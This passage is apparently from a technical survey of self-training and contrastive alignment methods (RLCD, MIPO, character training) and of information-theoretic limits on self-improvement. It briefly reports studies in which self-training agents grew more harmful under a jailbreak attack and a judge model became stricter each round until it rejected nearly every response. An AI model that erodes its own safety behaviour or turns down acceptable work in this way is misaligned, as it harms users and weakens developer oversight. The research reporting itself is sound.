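OPCD also depends on keeping the teacher fixed. Accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 18.8 per cent when the student and teacher shared the same changing weights, compared with 53.9 per cent when the teacher was frozen. On the medical questions, a 3B model scored 50.0 per cent with shared weights and 56.8 per cent with a frozen teacher. Ye and colleagues found that training without a fixed teacher could diverge after some steps. The fixed prompted model therefore helps keep training stable, even though the student ends up performing somewhat better than it.

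### How far RLCD went beyond distillation

RLCD's experiments are still the most direct test of what the negative prompt contributes, because Yang and colleagues also trained a model by context distillation from the same positive prompts. The experiments date from 2023, and their LLaMA models are small and weak by today's standards. For each comparison, human raters judged 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, rescaled so that the two sides' scores add up to 9 and a tie gives each side 4.5. GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs.

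| Size of the model that wrote the training data | Goal | Human scores, RLCD against context distillation | GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Harmlessness | 4.51 to 4.49 | 69.7% |
| 7B | Helpfulness | 5.73 to 3.27 | 89.5% |
| 7B | Story outlines | 5.67 to 3.33 | 71.8% |
| 30B | Harmlessness | 4.80 to 4.20 | 64.5% |
| 30B | Helpfulness | 5.72 to 3.28 | 74.9% |
| 30B | Story outlines | 5.78 to 3.22 | 62.2% |

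Human raters and GPT-4 both judged RLCD's outputs clearly better on helpfulness and outlines, but they disagreed on harmlessness at 7B. There, GPT-4 chose RLCD more than twice as often as the distilled model, while the human raters saw practically no difference. One possible reason is length, since model judges are known to favor long answers and RLCD's replies to the harmlessness prompts averaged 67 tokens, compared with 27 for the distilled model. A reward model trained on separate human preference data also scored RLCD's harmlessness outputs higher, with an average of 1.43 compared with 0.80, but reward models can have the same bias.

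Length also accounted for part of the difference in helpfulness. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the distilled model replied "The light bulb," while the RLCD model wrote a paragraph on the phonograph, the film camera and the history of electric lighting. Most people would call the paragraph more helpful. In another example, a user in Brooklyn wanted directions to the Gershwin Theatre in Manhattan. The RLCD model confidently gave a route by subway to 42nd Street, then three blocks on foot to 47th Street, but placed the entrance at 50th Street. The distilled model offered a driving time and an odd question about going home. RLCD's answer looks much more like a helpful reply, but nobody could follow it to the theater. The contrast had made the model more forthcoming but had not improved its knowledge of geography.

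Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments at 7B to isolate what made RLCD work. In one, they changed the competing AI-feedback method so that both answers in each pair came from the positive prompt before a model judged them. This hardly helped the competing method. GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 81.2 per cent of harmlessness cases, compared with 84.8 per cent against ordinary AI feedback, and on helpfulness the figure rose from 85.4 to 89.9 per cent. They conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters, not the wording of the positive one.

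The other experiment kept RLCD's contrast pairs but let a judging model relabel them. When a 7B model both wrote and judged the texts, GPT-4 preferred the outputs of the model trained on the original labels in 86.0 per cent of harmlessness cases. At 30B, that fell to 54.6 per cent, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the relabeled version in 63.6 per cent of cases. So at 7B, the contrast between the texts helped little when a poor judge decided which one was better. This also weakens the conclusion from the first experiment, where the same poor judge had labeled the pairs. RLCD mainly gave a small model an easy way to get usable labels, and a better judge removed most of that advantage.

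Yang and colleagues compare RLCD with AI feedback, context distillation, and the untrained LLaMA without either description, but not with the untrained model given the positive description in its prompt. Their results show that RLCD outperforms one way of training the positive prompt's effect into the weights, but not whether it outperforms the prompt itself. Context distillation is an imperfect substitute for the prompted model because a distilled model can perform worse than the prompted model it learns from, as it did with Zheng and colleagues' documents. DLMA, a related method tested on a later model, outperformed its prompted starting model, which fills part of this gap.

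### Turning up the strength of a prompt

Nam and colleagues' main test compares their trained model with a prompted one. Their method, MIPO, trains a model to adapt its answers to the person asking. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of random variables and add either "I have a math PhD" or "I am in 7th grade". In each training pair, the chosen response comes from the query with the user's context, while the rejected response comes from the same query with no context or with another user's. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on these pairs.

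The best possible score for an answer y is again a log ratio, this time between its probabilities with and without the context:

r(x, y, c) = log [π₀(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x)]

Averaged over answers and contexts, this ratio is the mutual information between them, given the query, and the method takes its name from that. Unlike RLCD, MIPO trains and tests the model with the context still in its prompt. The starting point is therefore already the prompted model, and the target is

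π*(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x, c) × [π₀(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x)]^(1/β)

In the earlier example with three responses, the positive prompt raised the probability of the good response from 0.20 to 0.50. If that prompt is the context and β = 1, MIPO's target raises the probability to 0.78.

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models and three collections of queries. Two collections come from real users, and GPT-4o inferred each user's preferences from the answers they had chosen. Judges from the same model families compared the outputs with the users' preferred answers or, in the third collection, with answers by GPT-4o. The next table gives win rates averaged over the three collections.

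| Model | Query only | Prompted with the user's context | Fine-tuned on its own prompted answers | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42 | 77 | 78 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 | 79 | 84 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16 | 47 | 45 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31 | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | 69 | 70 | 71 |

The trained models improve on the prompted models by 3 to 16 per cent, except for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which improves by 51 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because Nam and colleagues report the best of several ways of choosing the rejected answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone usually helped little, as expected when a model imitates text it already produces. Most of the gain came from adding the rejected answers.

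A 70B Llama trained in this way also won 54 to 62 per cent of comparisons with the prompted version, according to four stronger judges. This suggests that the method doesn't only help weak models, even though the gain had nearly vanished at 7B. Learning leveled off after 6,000 to 7,000 training steps in the runs that Nam and colleagues plotted.

One example illustrates this improvement. A query quoted a conversation in which a woman decides to join a colleague for lunch because she longs for a salad, and the user asked, in the context, for an analysis of her motives that considered relations between colleagues and her emotions. The prompted model focused on the salad, while the MIPO model discussed the motives the user had asked about. Both models had all the information they needed in the prompt, and training made the model give that information more weight.

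If training only amplifies the prompt's effect, the same result should be possible without training. In *Context Steering*, Jerry Zhi-Yang He, Sashrika Pandey and colleagues (2024) run a model twice at each step, with and without the context, and multiply the difference between the two sets of predictions by a number the developer chooses. A larger number strengthens the context's influence and a smaller one weakens it, with the weights unchanged. This is close to MIPO's target, but it adjusts one token at a time instead of whole answers. The method would be the natural control for any claim that contrastive training goes beyond prompting. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues include it, so their results can't show whether training improved the model or only amplified the prompt's effect.

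### Learning from two weak answers

Training on a contrast pair can improve a model even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, as long as it is better than the rejected one by some measure of quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a general principle. Fine-tuning on the chosen answer alone hurts or at best doesn't help, but according to the hypothesis, training on the pair can take the model beyond the quality of that answer.

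In the cleanest experiment, μ is the number of section headings in bold type. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Preference training on pairs in which three headings beat two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to prefer more headings and went far beyond the three it was shown. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

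This is a pure case of "more" meaning stronger. The pairs rank three above two but don't indicate how many would be too many. Similarly for conduct, a contrast between "harmless" and "harmful" can give a model a direction, but something else has to set the point where caution becomes useless refusal, such as the KL penalty, an early stop or a second contrast.

The effects on general quality are much smaller and more welcome. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling. The chosen answers were no better than what the model already wrote, yet its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence on its own, but the principle also held at full scale. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer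 a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's. Over 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an open model trained on answers from much larger models, judged by GPT-4o.

They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classification method. Two teachers can each be misleading on their own, but if one is better than the other, the difference between them still points in a useful direction. With high probability, a student that is already stronger than both can learn from that difference. The theorem requires somebody to know which teacher is better. In the experiments, this was known from the sizes of the models. In RLCD, the developer determines it by writing one prompt as positive and the other as negative.

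### Lasting without the prompt

Models trained with RLCD and OPCD keep the new behavior without the prompt. MIPO does not show whether its models would do the same, because they receive the user's context in every test. It is harder to say whether trained behavior survives attempts to remove it.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, test this for an assistant's personality. They wrote eleven constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters such as a sarcastic, a loving and a malevolent assistant. Training has two stages:

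1. A larger outside model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers queries with the constitution in its prompt. The student answers them without it. Direct preference optimization trains the student to prefer the outside model's answers.
2. The student then writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on these as well.

The outside teacher means that the method as a whole isn't feedback-free, although the second stage uses only the student's own text.

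To test whether a character persists, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as to drop any role-play and respond in a natural, genuine way. A separate classifier then tried to recognize the character from the answer. Characters that existed only in a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Characters produced by steering internal activations persisted better on two of the three models and poorly on the third. Trained characters were the most robust on average.

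A second test began each conversation with a reply from the original, untrained model and then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". That reply makes the trained model more likely to return to its old manner. After the first stage alone, the classifier's F1 scores, which here measure how accurately it recognized the character, were 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B. After the second stage, they rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The student had generated all the text that produced this increase, which is good evidence that self-generated data can make a behavior last. The cause may simply be that the self-conversations ran for ten turns, which gave the model practice at staying in character beyond its first reply.

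GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, also rated the trained characters' responses as more coherent than the prompted ones' in 89 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 93 per cent for Qwen, but in only 57 per cent for Gemma, whose prompted roles were less exaggerated. The training examples included answers from the same GLM model, so it was probably biased towards the trained versions. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity.

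Why should weights hold a character better than a prompt does? Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, provide a possible answer by looking inside models. They worked with ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, power and tradition. For each value they collected answers under an empty system prompt and under one that told the model to prioritize the value. In both conditions GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The difference between the average internal activations of the two groups gives a direction, or value vector:

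v = average activation when the value is expressed − average activation when it is not

This yields an intrinsic vector from the answers without a value prompt and a prompted vector from the answers with one. The two overlapped considerably, and pushing the activations along either one made the model express the value more. But each vector also had a distinct part, which suggests that a prompt does more than switch on what the weights do anyway. The part found only in the intrinsic vector made answers more varied, while the part found only in the prompted vector made the model more obedient to instructions in general, even in unrelated tasks such as translation and in attempts to talk it out of its safety rules.

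Moving a prompt into the weights may therefore change more than where the behavior is stored. A prompted value depends partly on the model's tendency to follow instructions, which can also lead the model to follow a later instruction that conflicts with the value. That would fit the collapse of the prompted characters, but the link is a conjecture. Han and colleagues studied finished assistants, whose intrinsic values came from ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, and did not compare a model before and after a prompt was trained into its weights.

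Training also does not guarantee the variety that they associate with intrinsic values. In samples of RLCD's harmlessness replies at 7B, only 66 per cent of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 92 per cent for the distilled model and 95 per cent for the untrained one. This was because the RLCD model often refused in the same words. MIPO, however, made answers more varied, since it rewards answers that differ between users.

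### Distinctions the prompted model could not draw

Showing that training has sharpened a model's judgement requires a fixed set of cases on which the trained model separates acceptable from unacceptable better than the prompted model can at any strength. OPCD's safety task comes closest, because it requires this kind of judgement and the trained models did better by 4 to 14 points. Answers were scored against the test data's human labels, which the student never trained on. Even so, the student may only have become more consistent. A prompted model that classifies a statement correctly in seven attempts out of ten can already draw the distinction, and training could raise that to ten. A majority vote over several prompted answers would show how much of the gain comes from consistency, but the experiment's baselines do not include one.

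MIPO's results in mathematics raise the same doubt. The rejected answer belongs to a different question, so the pair contains no information about which solution is correct. Llama 3.2 1B still improved from 38 to 45 per cent on average over two mathematics and two science tests, while fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reduced its average to 35 per cent. Larger models gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points. Learning to stick to the question may be enough to explain these gains. The average scores don't show whether the model solved new kinds of problem or solved familiar ones more often.

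Maiya and colleagues, in their work on character training, make the most explicit claim that training goes beyond the text. Their constitutions describe only desired traits, but the trained models also became less inclined to adopt opposite ones. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as learning the spirit of the constitution and not just the letter. They designed the second stage, which trains the model on its own reflections, to teach finer details of a character than the constitution contains. In one reflection, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant decided that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The principles restated the constitution, so at most the acronym was new. The model wrote this before it had trained on any reflections, so the second stage could only reinforce a detail the model could already produce. The original model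 with the constitution in its prompt might have invented similar details if asked for the same biography. Maiya and colleagues describe their account of how the reflections help as speculation, and suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the reflections to find out.

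## Does the data processing inequality rule out any gain?

It is hard to show by experiment whether self-training adds anything or only strengthens what the model already had. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to offer a more general answer. Roughly, processing a record of something cannot reveal more about it than the record already contained. If blur has wiped out the digits in a photograph of a number plate, any digits that sharpening software fills in are only a guess. By the same reasoning, a model that trains on its own outputs should never gain information about the intended standard.

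### The inequality and its proof

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that Y provides about X. It equals the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and it is never negative. The conditional mutual information I(X;Z | Y) is the average number of further bits that Z provides about X once Y is known.

Three variables form a chain, X → Y → Z, if Z depends on X only through Y. In the example of the photograph, X is the number plate, Y is the blurred picture and Z is the crisp one. The inequality is

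if X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. It uses the chain rule, by which the information in two variables together is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. This gives two ways to split what Y and Z together tell about X:

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

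In a chain, someone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X;Z | Y) is zero. Equating the two right-hand sides then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | Z)

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The two are equal if the processing loses nothing relevant to X.

### From the standard to the next model

For self-training, let X be the intended standard, Z the weights of the current model, D the training data that this model writes, and Z′ the weights of the next model. The standard has to be uncertain for these quantities to mean anything. One can imagine a stranger who finds the model and has to guess what its developer wants. The weights may already give the stranger some clues, because people with standards of their own wrote the pretraining text. If nothing else enters the process, then

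X → Z → D → Z′, and therefore I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z)

This chain describes a new model trained only on the data. Fine-tuning usually starts from the current weights, so Z′ depends on both Z and D. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers this case. D comes only from Z and chance, so Z and D together carry exactly as much information about X as Z alone, and the bound is the same. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because chance events unrelated to the developer's wishes carry no information about them.

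The argument also requires that the training recipe not depend on the standard in any other way. In a blog post defending the inequality against supposed counterexamples, Nottingham points out that information can enter through the choice of processing. In one counterexample, subtracting the true mean from some data makes the data more useful, but whoever designed that step had to know the mean.

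In a similar case from alignment research, the RLCD researchers removed mentions of politeness from their prompts. Nobody labeled any pairs, but the researchers' judgement of earlier outputs entered the training through the new wording. Trying 30 prompts and keeping the one that gives the best behavior can also convey up to log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits about what the developer considers best.

### Closed and open loops

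A closed loop is training in which everything after the first model depends only on that model and on chance. Li and colleagues contrast this with an open loop, where an outside signal S affects which outputs the training keeps or reinforces. The signal must carry information about X that the loop does not already have. Applying the inequality to Z and S together, and then the chain rule, gives a bound for one round:

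I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z) + I(X;S | Z)

The last term is the information the signal adds for someone who already has the model. Their examples of such signals include proof checkers, software tests, fixed judges and a fixed constitution, and they list Constitutional AI among the methods that succeed by holding their principles constant. By this criterion, even the strictest feedback-free self-alignment is open, because the developer supplies the principle text. Training can add at most as much information about the standard as the text does.

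A small example shows the difference between the text and the data. Suppose a developer wants one of two responses to the question about mixing cleaning products: an answer with a warning, or a refusal. A reader who has studied the base model thoroughly puts the chances at 60 per cent for the warning and 40 per cent for the refusal. The missing information is

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

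If the developer writes "Answer the question, but include a warning", this one sentence supplies all 0.97 bits.

Now suppose the developer gives only the vague prompts "responsible response" and "irresponsible response", and would have given the same ones in either case. The model writes 10,000 contrast pairs. By Bayes' rule, each pair multiplies the reader's odds by the probability of that pair if the developer wants warnings, divided by its probability if the developer wants refusals. The model and the prompts are the same in both cases, so this ratio is always one:

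(0.6 / 0.4) × 1¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 1.5

The odds are still 60 to 40, so 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain. Even a careless human rater would contribute more. If the rater applies the developer's standard but makes a mistake one time in five, a single choice between a warning and a refusal supplies 0.27 bits on average.

The bound also limits the gain from repeating training on the same text. Suppose the developer does write the clear sentence, but the first round of training transfers it imperfectly and the new weights still leave 0.3 bits uncertain. A second round can supply at most those 0.3 bits. If it supplies all of them, I(X;S | Z) is then zero, and a third round can add no more than a closed loop could. Over any number of rounds, the total cannot exceed what the base model and the text contain together.

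Li and colleagues emphasize that an outside signal must stay fixed while the model changes. This keeps the signal from drifting, but it can still run out of new information. People can keep supplying information because a new case may bring out a preference they have never written down, whereas a constitution's words stay the same. Having the model judge its own answers against the constitution doesn't change this, since the verdicts come from the same weights and text. A frozen copy of the starting model, such as the teacher in on-policy context distillation, can restore information the student has lost, but it can't supply any that the starting model never had.

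### A different kind of information gain

Wang and colleagues also introduce a quantity called learnable information gain, which can be positive even in a closed loop. This looks like a contradiction, but the quantity measures something else. They studied loops in which a model writes mathematics problems and a solver is trained on its own answers to them. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million weights to predict that round's text. The learnable information gain of the next round is how much harder the new text is to predict:

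C = average cost of the new text − average cost of the old text

The cost of a text is the negative log of its probability under the small model, averaged over its tokens. For text from a distribution p and a model with distribution q, the average cost is H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of p. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, then

C = KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

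Every term compares one round's text with another's, and none includes the intended standard. In the example with two responses, suppose each response is a single token and the old round had 60 per cent warnings and 40 per cent refusals. If the new round reverses these shares, C is +0.12 bits. If warnings rise to 90 per cent, C is −0.18 bits, because the common response has become more common and the text is easier to predict. Neither figure depends on which response the developer wants.

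Wang and colleagues describe the gain as information that contributes to better performance, but a round of unfamiliar nonsense would also score highly, so a high gain doesn't show that a loop has found the right standard. In practice, a low gain works well as a warning that the loop has begun to repeat itself. Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping when it stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 39.0 per cent after all 15 rounds.

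### Must a closed loop get worse?

Li and colleagues call collapse "a predicted outcome" of a closed loop. The inequality alone does not support this, because it allows the information to stay the same. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show what perfect self-imitation would do. If a successor R trains on text from a model Q, its expected loss is

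H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

Only the second term depends on R, and it reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q.

Losses come from imperfections, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The simplest is a limited sample. If each new model copies the proportions in N sampled answers, the chance that two random answers differ falls by a fraction 1/N per round on average. With a 60/40 split between two answers and 100 samples per round, the first round lowers this chance from 48 to 47.5 per cent on average. Over many rounds, one of the two answers disappears through random variation.

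Li and colleagues give an example of a closed loop going wrong, in which a judge model checks whether responses meet requirements such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each new judge was trained on the previous one's verdicts. The judge accepted fewer responses in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same and its criticisms looked reasonable each time. Li and colleagues describe this only briefly, as ongoing work, and don't name the model or report the number of rounds or the acceptance rates.

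The inequality also doesn't explain why the judge became stricter, since it is equally consistent with a judge that gradually accepts everything. Growing strictness doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has lost information. If every response's score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and lowering the pass mark by that amount restores the original verdicts.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about decline, that safety must erode when a group of AI agents learns only from its own interactions. Several of them later worked on learnable information gain. Their theorem needs two conditions beyond the data processing inequality. Some safe responses must have become so rare that the training samples often miss them, and the probability of a missed response must then shrink on average. Both conditions are plausible for some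 loops, but each loop has to be checked for them.

In their experiment, agents built on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on questions they generated themselves. Under a standard attack that tries to break a model's safety rules, the average harmfulness of their answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The agents also did worse on a test of truthfulness. The attack already produced fairly harmful answers before training, so the training further weakened safety behavior that was already weak.

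Models have improved in other closed loops too. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had base models write text with no prompt and trained each model on about five million tokens of its own text, with no filter or judge. Qwen2.5-0.5B got better at several tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, though one of the gains in mathematics soon faded. Training on the same amount of text from a public collection did not have this effect. Under the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B gained nothing in mathematics and got worse at coding. The inequality applies to both models, so it can't explain why one improved and the other didn't.

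Outside information doesn't guarantee improvement either. One training loop in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* checked answers against the true solutions, but accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent in the fourth round and fell to 28.9 per cent by the fifteenth.

### Carrying information and acting on it

Results can improve or worsen because I(X;Z) measures what an ideal reader could work out from the weights, not how the model behaves. If all the weights of a well-aligned model were shuffled according to a known rule, the model would write gibberish, but the weights would still carry all their information about the standard because the reader could undo the shuffle. Similarly, in the example with two responses, a model that always gives the opposite of the intended response is as informative as one that always gives the intended response, since a reader who knows about the reversal can infer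 the standard from it.

A model's behavior can also improve without new information. The instruction "Answer the question, but include a warning" is unambiguous, but training can still make a model follow it more consistently. The inequality therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which trained models beat prompted ones.

Even a fully closed loop can bring a model closer to the standard on average. Suppose the base model gives warnings 60 per cent of the time and refusals 40 per cent, matching the reader's estimate of what the developer wants. The model's average rate of agreement with the developer is then

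0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If self-training makes the model always give its more common response, which is a simple case of sharpening, average agreement rises to 60 per cent. Only developers who wanted warnings benefit, while agreement falls from 40 per cent to zero for those who wanted refusals.

Here the inequality does prevent any closed loop from raising the average above 60 per cent, because nothing in the base model distinguishes the two kinds of developer any better than that. The argument proves that such a ceiling exists, but not how high it is or how far below it the model starts. The ceiling's height depends on what pretraining has already put into the weights. Zenil and colleagues similarly argue that all research methods are subject to the same limit, so the limit can't show which one will work best.

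The essayist Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, goes further and argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye". How much a model learns from its data also depends on how much computation it uses to process them. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a strong program's games contain no information beyond the rules. A language model can still learn to play well from records of those games, because they contain the results of computation it would otherwise have to do itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops this idea by measuring what is often called usable information, the information available to a reasoner with limited computing power.

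This is a good reply when the answer already follows from what the model has. For example, a proof checker can be a short program with about as little information as a short text, yet running it on new proofs can remain useful for a long time. A model might similarly work out at length what a principle implies in a difficult case, then train on the conclusion. In the example with the vague prompts, however, the base model and the wording are the same whether the developer wants warnings or refusals. More computation could establish which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but not which of the two responses the developer wants.

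## How can a model improve without new information?

A model can improve without new information by doing work during training that it would otherwise have to do while answering. For example, the equation 3x + 7 = 40 already determines x, so by the data processing inequality, the solution "x is 11" adds no information. Most people would still find the solution more useful because they don't have to work it out. Self-training may help a model in the same way. Whether this explains better behavior depends on whether the model and its written principles determine how to behave as fully as the equation determines x.

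### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. On a standard account, a statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits of information, so a statement that was certain to be true carries none. Logical truths are certain, and whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" is a logical truth. It seems to follow that no valid argument adds information.

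D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, review several responses to this result. Carl Hempel accepted it. He held that Pythagoras' theorem asserts nothing beyond the axioms of geometry and is new only psychologically, to people who had not noticed that the axioms imply it. Michael Dummett called such a view nonsense, because it would mean that anyone who accepted the axioms knew every theorem, and that mathematics was only a matter of writing things down. Jaakko Hintikka named the problem the "scandal of deduction" and proposed two measures of information. Some possibilities seem consistent with a statement until somebody proves that they contradict it. Surface information counts these possibilities as open, while depth information ignores them. Deduction increases surface information and leaves depth information unchanged. Hintikka, in *Complexity of information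 extraction in logical semantics*, later connected the two measures to the length of the computation that a proof takes.

Hintikka's measures treat arguments built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if" as completely uninformative, because a truth table can check them mechanically. D'Agostino and Floridi object that no practical method is known for checking all such arguments. A truth table for 30 basic statements has more than a billion rows. They look instead at what a reasoner has to suppose along the way. For example, the premises might be that a bottle holds either bleach or ammonia and that both need an open window. To conclude that the window should be open, one supposes first that the bottle holds bleach and then that it holds ammonia, and neither supposition is in the premises. The more deeply an argument nests such suppositions, the more computation it takes and the more a limited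 reasoner gains from its conclusion.

Psychologists have also studied this puzzle. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo (2024) collects cases in which people learn without observing anything new, such as by doing thought experiments or explaining something to themselves. Lombrozo attributes this to minds' limited resources and changing goals, which mean they have to build the representation a task needs when they need it. They may already have had the information, but not in a form that could guide a decision.

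### What a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea of a limited reasoner into a definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reasoner is able to use. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X is the average surprise under the best of these rules:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over rules f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

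Usable information, which they call V-information, is the amount by which seeing X lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose X is a pair of random bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But a reader who can look at only one position learns nothing about Y, because the other bit is equally likely to match or differ. A program that overwrites both positions with the value of Y raises the usable information from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one.

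Decryption is a more practical example. To a reasoner with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information, but only the plain text is useful to anyone else. Xu and colleagues write that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

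V-information requires someone to name the Y of interest. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* drops that requirement and measures how much structure a limited reasoner can learn from data X. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, one looks for the program that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The first part, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity, and the second is the randomness that remains. In one experiment, language models learned to predict rows of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule, in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbors. Rule 15 produced regular patterns that the models learned almost immediately. Rule 30 produced patterns that the models could not distinguish from pure noise, and they learned nothing. Rule 54 produced complex but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept improving as training went on.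 All three rules are equally short, so the differences came from the patterns that emerged when each rule was applied repeatedly.

This explains how AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and games against itself, could fill a large network with knowledge of openings and tactics. But epiplexity, by design, does not measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task. A model could learn a lot of intricate structure from its own text without getting any closer to behaving as its developer wants.

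### Sharpening

A language model could hold unused information because recognizing a good response is easier than finding one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on this difference. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. A model may therefore assign its highest probability to a response that it seldom writes.

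They call a score that comes entirely from the base model a self-reward, r_self(y | x). It can be the model's own rating of the response or its confidence. In their theorems, it is the log-probability of the whole response, log π_base(y | x). Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward.

Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model can give only the five responses in the table. The numbers are invented.

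| Response | Base model | Sharpened, β = 1 | Sharpened, β = 0.25 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| "It is Sydney." | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "It is Canberra." | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| "It is Melbourne." | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| "Canberra, of course." | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most probable response is correct, but many programs decode greedily, taking the likeliest word at each step. Here the first word would be "It", with a probability of 0.60, and the likeliest continuation gives the wrong answer, Sydney. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once its probability exceeds one half, so even mild sharpening fixes the mistake in this example.

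The sharpened columns show the two families of algorithm that they study. One uses reinforcement learning with the self-reward and a KL penalty. Its ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1 this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The other family draws N responses per query, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on the responses kept. With five draws, the chance that none is "Canberra." is only 0.64⁵ ≈ 11 per cent.

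Near-ties are harder for reinforcement learning than for selecting among N draws. When two responses both appear among the draws, even a tiny lead decides which one the program keeps. In reinforcement learning, two responses with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.35 would have almost equal rewards, and squaring would barely separate them. The theorems for reinforcement learning therefore require a minimum gap between the top response and the runner-up.

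Both families depend on coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces its own top response y*:

C = average over queries of 1 / π_base(y* | x)

For the question about Australia, this is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. If the top response had a probability of one in a million, it would take about a million draws to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on the best of N comes close to this limit.

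Exploration can help when the probabilities follow a pattern. Suppose the log-probability of every response is a weighted sum of d known features, up to a constant. Common responses then reveal the weights, and the weights indicate which rare response would score highest. With a bonus for exploring, reinforcement learning needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d, whereas C can grow exponentially. Huang and colleagues call this case stylized, since anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model by multiplying them by a constant. Exploration still only finds the response that already scores highest under the base model.

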